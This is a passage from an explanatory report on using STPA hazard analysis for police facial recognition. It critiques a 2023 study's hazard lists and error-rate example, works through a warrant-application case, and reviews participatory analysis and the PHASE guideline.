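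For human operators, analysts commonly consider poor feedback, mistaken beliefs about the system and errors in instructions, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026). Analysts can turn each finding into a testable requirement. Beginners often find this last step difficult, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure to help them and to make gaps easier for reviewers to find.

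### The Naval Postgraduate School study

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) appear to have been the first to apply STPA to police facial recognition, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*. They worked at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university in California. Four machine learning researchers and one STPA expert did the analysis.

The researchers had no direct access to the police version of the software or its data, so they used patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and public technical documentation. They also requested limited access to the system for evaluation.

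The researchers identified nine losses. Four affect society: loss of justice, public resources, opportunity for a group of people, and privacy. Five affect individuals: physical harm or harassment, lost opportunities, lost time and money, lost confidence in the justice system, and loss of privacy or autonomy. "Loss of justice" includes failing to convict the guilty as well as convicting the innocent, so a system that never returned a match would not count as safe.

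The study then lists 21 hazards, numbered 1 to 22 with no number 4. The table below groups them by subject, and its last column shows which hazards do not appear in the study's tables of unsafe control actions.

| Subject | Hazards | Hazards with no unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators and rules | Wrongful warrant; biased investigator; no guidance or a lax confidence setting; too much confidence in results; operator error or poor training; unauthorised use | Biased investigator; no guidance or a lax confidence setting; operator error or poor training |
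| Probe image | Evading face detection; unverified editing; face missed or wrongly located | Unverified editing |
| Gallery | Leaked identities; offender missing; tampering; too few photos of a person; mislabelled photos; wrong identity attached; out-of-date images | Leaked identities |
| Matching | False match; missed match; unequal accuracy between groups; framing someone by deceiving the software; self-reinforcing errors | None |

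The researchers' diagram has one side for developing the software and one for using it in police work. The last column has gaps because they analysed only the development side in detail. The development team is the controller, and its decisions fall into three phases: defining the problem and choosing data, designing the model, and deploying and monitoring the system.

The study identifies 32 unsafe control actions, grouped under 16 decisions in its final tables. Some entries describe trade-offs. If developers never update the gallery, its photographs become out of date and people who have recently become adults are missing. But frequent updates create more opportunities for mislabelling and tampering. Stricter criteria for including photographs keep out more bad records but may also exclude the offender.

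Another entry covers success measures. If developers ignore social harm when they define a good result, an investigator may trust the software too much. In the researchers' notes, this leads to a warrant for an innocent lookalike and then to a loss of justice. Developers influence such cases by deciding how the software presents its scores, but a detective, a witness and a judge must also make decisions before police can arrest anyone.

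The researchers say their analysis produces this kind of scenario "mechanically", including a witness who unknowingly confirms a false match. The published tables do not support that claim, because they contain no decision by a witness, an investigator or a judge. The five hazards without an unsafe control action include investigator bias and operator error, even though these are two of only four hazards that the study links to all nine losses.

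The list of hazards also departs from Leveson and Thomas's advice. It is at least twice as long as they recommend, and many entries, such as operator error and mislabelled photographs, are causes of hazards. A shorter list might have included "police seek to arrest someone who did not commit the crime" as one hazard, with false matches, poor training and old photographs among its causes. It would then have been much easier to notice that investigators' decisions were missing.

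According to one entry, a threshold or number of candidates set too low causes missed matches, and one set too high causes false matches. This is correct for the number of candidates but reversed for a similarity threshold. It would be correct for software that measures the distance between two faces, where a smaller number means a closer match, but in the study's own list of hazards, a low confidence setting is the lax one. A developer who followed the entry could lower the threshold to reduce false matches, which would increase them instead.

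### The New York example

The study also calculates that if police used software with 99.9% accuracy on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City, it would misidentify 5,400 people on average. The arithmetic is correct if 99.9% accuracy means that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of being misidentified, but it could mean several other things.

| What the 0.1% error rate measures | Use | Expected result |
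|---|---|---|
| False alerts per person scanned | 5.4 million people pass a live camera once | 5,400 false alerts |
| False matches per comparison | One search of a gallery of 5.4 million strangers | 5,400 false matches from that single search |
| Searches for absent people that return a stranger | 152,565 searches, all for people not in the gallery | About 153 searches that return a stranger |
| Searches for people in the gallery that miss them | Any number of searches | Missed matches only; the figure does not measure false ones |

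The number of searches in the third row comes from FBI testimony that Jatho and colleagues quote. The FBI's system received that many requests between December 2017 and April 2019, or almost 9,000 a month. For retrospective searches, the city's population matters only if its residents are in the gallery.

The New York example is closest to live facial recognition, but its error rate is far higher than the rates police now report. Police in London recorded one false alert per 274,000 faces in 2026. At that rate, scanning 5.4 million people would produce about 20 false alerts.

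High accuracy figures can hide serious disparities between demographic groups. For example, facial recognition software that is 99.0% accurate for one group and 99.9% accurate for another has an error rate ten times as high for the first.

### A worked example: applying for an arrest warrant

The following example is this report's own and applies STPA to a decision that the study did not analyse. The controller is an investigator who has a facial recognition match, and the control action is applying for an arrest warrant. The details come from Dillon's arrest, and many of them are allegations in his lawsuit.

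The analysis is meant to prevent two losses: an innocent person losing their liberty, income or reputation, and an offender who stays free hurting someone else. The corresponding hazards are that a warrant is in force against someone who did not commit the crime, and that police have good evidence against a dangerous offender but no warrant.

A judge decides whether to issue the warrant, so the application could also count as feedback to the judge. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing control with feedback rarely changes the results much, because the fourth step would find the same problems.

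| Unsafe action by the investigator | When it is hazardous | Dillon's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does not apply | Independent evidence links a dangerous person to the crime | Did not arise, as police had no such evidence against him |
| Applies | The evidence consists only of judgements about the suspect's face | The application relied on a "93% match" and a witness's choice |
| Applies with incomplete information | The investigator has evidence against the match | The application allegedly left out his denial and the licence plate search |
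| Applies too early | Nobody has properly checked where the suspect was | He lived 300 miles away, and a check found no sign of his vehicles |
| Applies too late | Records that could identify the offender may have disappeared | The application came eight months after the match |

The last two rows can both apply to one case. Dillon's investigator waited months but still applied before establishing where Dillon was on the night of the incident, so a rule that only made police wait longer would not have helped.

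Applying for a warrant is a single act, so it cannot continue too long, but the warrant itself can stay in force too long. A full analysis would therefore include withdrawing the warrant as a separate control action. It would be unsafe for an investigator to leave a warrant in force after learning of evidence that clears the suspect.

The next task is to explain why a conscientious investigator might make these mistakes. By Dillon's account, the investigator's process model had him as the offender from the day of the match. Several kinds of feedback that could have corrected him were missing or had no effect:

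- The search result allegedly came without the other candidates or any warning about the image.
- The lineup looked like new evidence but was not independent of the match.
- The licence plate search did not support the match, but there was apparently no rule that required the investigator to reconsider or to tell the judge.
- The judge could not ask about evidence that the application left out.

The search office also needs to know how each case ends. If its staff don't learn that prosecutors dropped a case, they may keep counting a false match as a success and report the next one the same way.

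The constraints below address these gaps.

| Constraint | How a police department could check it |
|---|---|
| The search office sends the original probe image, the full candidate list with scores, and a judgement of image quality | Inspect a random sample of reports, and ask the investigators who received them what the scores mean |
| The investigator does not apply without evidence that is independent of the suspect's appearance | Have a reviewer cross out everything based on appearance and judge whether the remaining evidence links the suspect to the crime |
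| The investigator checks where the suspect was and reports the result, whatever it is | Compare each application with the case file and count the omissions |
| The judge sees all known evidence against the match | Give judges practice applications with an obvious gap and record how many ask about it |
| Prosecutors tell the search office when they drop a case or clear a suspect | Compare the prosecutors' records with the office's log of searches |

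Indiana's lineup law imposes a constraint like the one on independent evidence, but at an earlier stage. The list omits a second examiner, who would only add another judgement about the suspect's face.

A reviewer who applied the crossing-out test to Dillon's application would have crossed out both the match and the witness's choice, leaving no known evidence to connect him to Jacksonville Beach. The constraint would therefore have stopped the application if someone had enforced it.

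The example uses facts that became known after the arrest, so this result does not show that STPA would have predicted it. Leveson and Thomas describe a separate method, CAST, for analysing accidents that have already happened.

Requiring independent evidence would also delay some correct arrests, because a face match is sometimes the only evidence police have. A department could estimate the harm from these delays using closed cases in which later evidence proved the match right. It would count how many of the original applications would have failed the crossing-out test, and how many of those suspects committed another crime before police found more evidence.

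### The people doing the analysis

Jatho and colleagues analysed a notional system, not any particular police department's procedures. They acknowledge that practice varies widely, from trained teams that verify each result to lone investigators with little or no training. A department would have to draw its own diagram, and might find that some of the feedback its policy describes does not exist in practice.

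The facial recognition analysis team included no police officers, judges, defence lawyers or people whom police had wrongly arrested. The researchers say that STPA depends much more on the experts involved than conventional safety analysis does. A detective could have explained how search results arrive, and a defence lawyer what warrant applications leave out. Their absence may help explain why the study has so little on operations.

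De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought more outsiders into an STPA. They studied software that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two people from civil society groups and two from the municipal ombudsman, which investigates citizens' complaints. Six of them annotated a map of the system in three-hour workshops, and the researchers combined their annotated maps into one for the analysis.

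The participants added complaint routes, political bodies and unanswered questions that were missing from the city's public register of algorithms. One hazard was that staff might handle each complaint separately and never notice that the same error had harmed many people. According to an internal assessment that the researchers obtained, errors were so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them. Police could have the same problem if they report no wrongful arrests but do not follow up their searches.

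The study is evidence that outsiders can improve the map, but it does not show how much they improve the final analysis. The researchers had internal documents as well as the participants' comments, and they did not compare the result with an analysis based on the documents alone. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part. One ombudsman employee described mapping systems as "a completely different way of thinking" from their work on how decisions affect people. Another noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

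A map of police facial recognition would have a similar weakness. It could show that a suspect's denial should reach the judge, but not what an arrest did to the suspect's family. People who have been arrested could help decide which losses matter most.

### Later guidance

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They based it on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and software that makes images for storyboards. They had better access to developers than Jatho and colleagues did. For the insulin pump, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

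PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but adds guidance for AI. It has analysts consider poor performance and social harms, such as loss of justice or privacy, as well as physical danger. It recommends starting with two to six hazards for the part of the system under study, which would help analysts avoid a list as long as the 2023 study's.

The sepsis example shows why testing the software alone is not enough. An audit could find the warning system acceptably accurate, but a baby could still die if a doctor misunderstood or overtrusted a warning. Similarly, a detective can misread the scores from police software that did well in laboratory tests.

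The guideline also has a short criminal justice example in which a judge uses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards include the judge misunderstanding the prediction, but the worked table of unsafe actions covers only the judge entering wrong or incomplete data. It does not cover how the judge uses the prediction, which is the decision that directly affects the defendant. PHASE also leaves writing safety requirements outside its scope, although a police department would need them to change its procedures.

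Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that describing every relationship as control or feedback can miss cooperation and social influence. An analysis could leave out, for example, a detective's reluctance to question a respected colleague. Different analysts may also omit different parts of a system, so the researchers suggest having several people carry out the analysis and compare their lists. This would expose disagreements, but a group with similar backgrounds could still overlook the same hazard.

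### Whether it finds hazards in advance

Nobody seems to have tested STPA's predictions about police facial recognition against later wrongful arrests. The 2023 study describes a warrant for an innocent lookalike, but the ACLU had sued Detroit over such an arrest two years earlier. Finding a known problem shows that STPA can organise existing knowledge, which is useful but easier than predicting new problems.

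The same doubt applies to the study's other example, a risk score for patients who might misuse prescription drugs. The researchers say STPA immediately revealed that the score was meant to prevent overdoses but designed to reduce the illegal diversion of drugs. They also say other researchers had already found this mismatch after substantial work. Since the team drew on earlier research about these scores, the speed of its analysis is weak evidence for the method.

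A better test would use a system that is not yet in wide use, such as the face-scanning app that US immigration authorities plan to give to local police. Some teams could analyse it with STPA while others simply discussed what might go wrong, all with the same information and time. After a few years, independent reviewers could count how many real incidents each team had foreseen. They would also need to count the warnings that had not come true, because a team could foresee almost everything by writing a very long list.

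Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are right, an analysis that uses all four can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the circumstances in which each action would be dangerous. The 2023 study used nearly the same types but did not examine the investigator's decisions.

### Ranking risks and deciding whether to use the system

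STPA is a worst-case analysis and has no step for estimating likelihood. A guide from the Finnish research centre VTT treats setting priorities as an extension to STPA's four steps. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause, but this would not help much with the 2023 study because many of its hazards link to most of the losses.

Police departments can combine the hazard analysis with evidence from actual cases. The five wrongful arrests compared earlier suggest that requiring independent evidence should take priority over spending money on image quality. But five known arrests are a small and unrepresentative sample, so a department should also check its own dropped cases.

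The method is also of limited use for deciding whether police should use facial recognition at all. Leveson and Thomas say that a hazard should not be a state the system must normally be in to do its job. For example, an aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly. Live facial recognition works by scanning thousands of innocent people, so by the same rule the scanning is not a hazard, even though it is what opponents of mass scanning object to.

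An analyst can partly avoid this problem by listing surveillance as a loss, as Jatho and colleagues did. The analysis might then show that only turning off the cameras would prevent it. Rismani and colleagues similarly expect their approach to help identify systems that nobody can adequately control. But neither method determines how much privacy people should give up to catch a wanted offender, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that for them.
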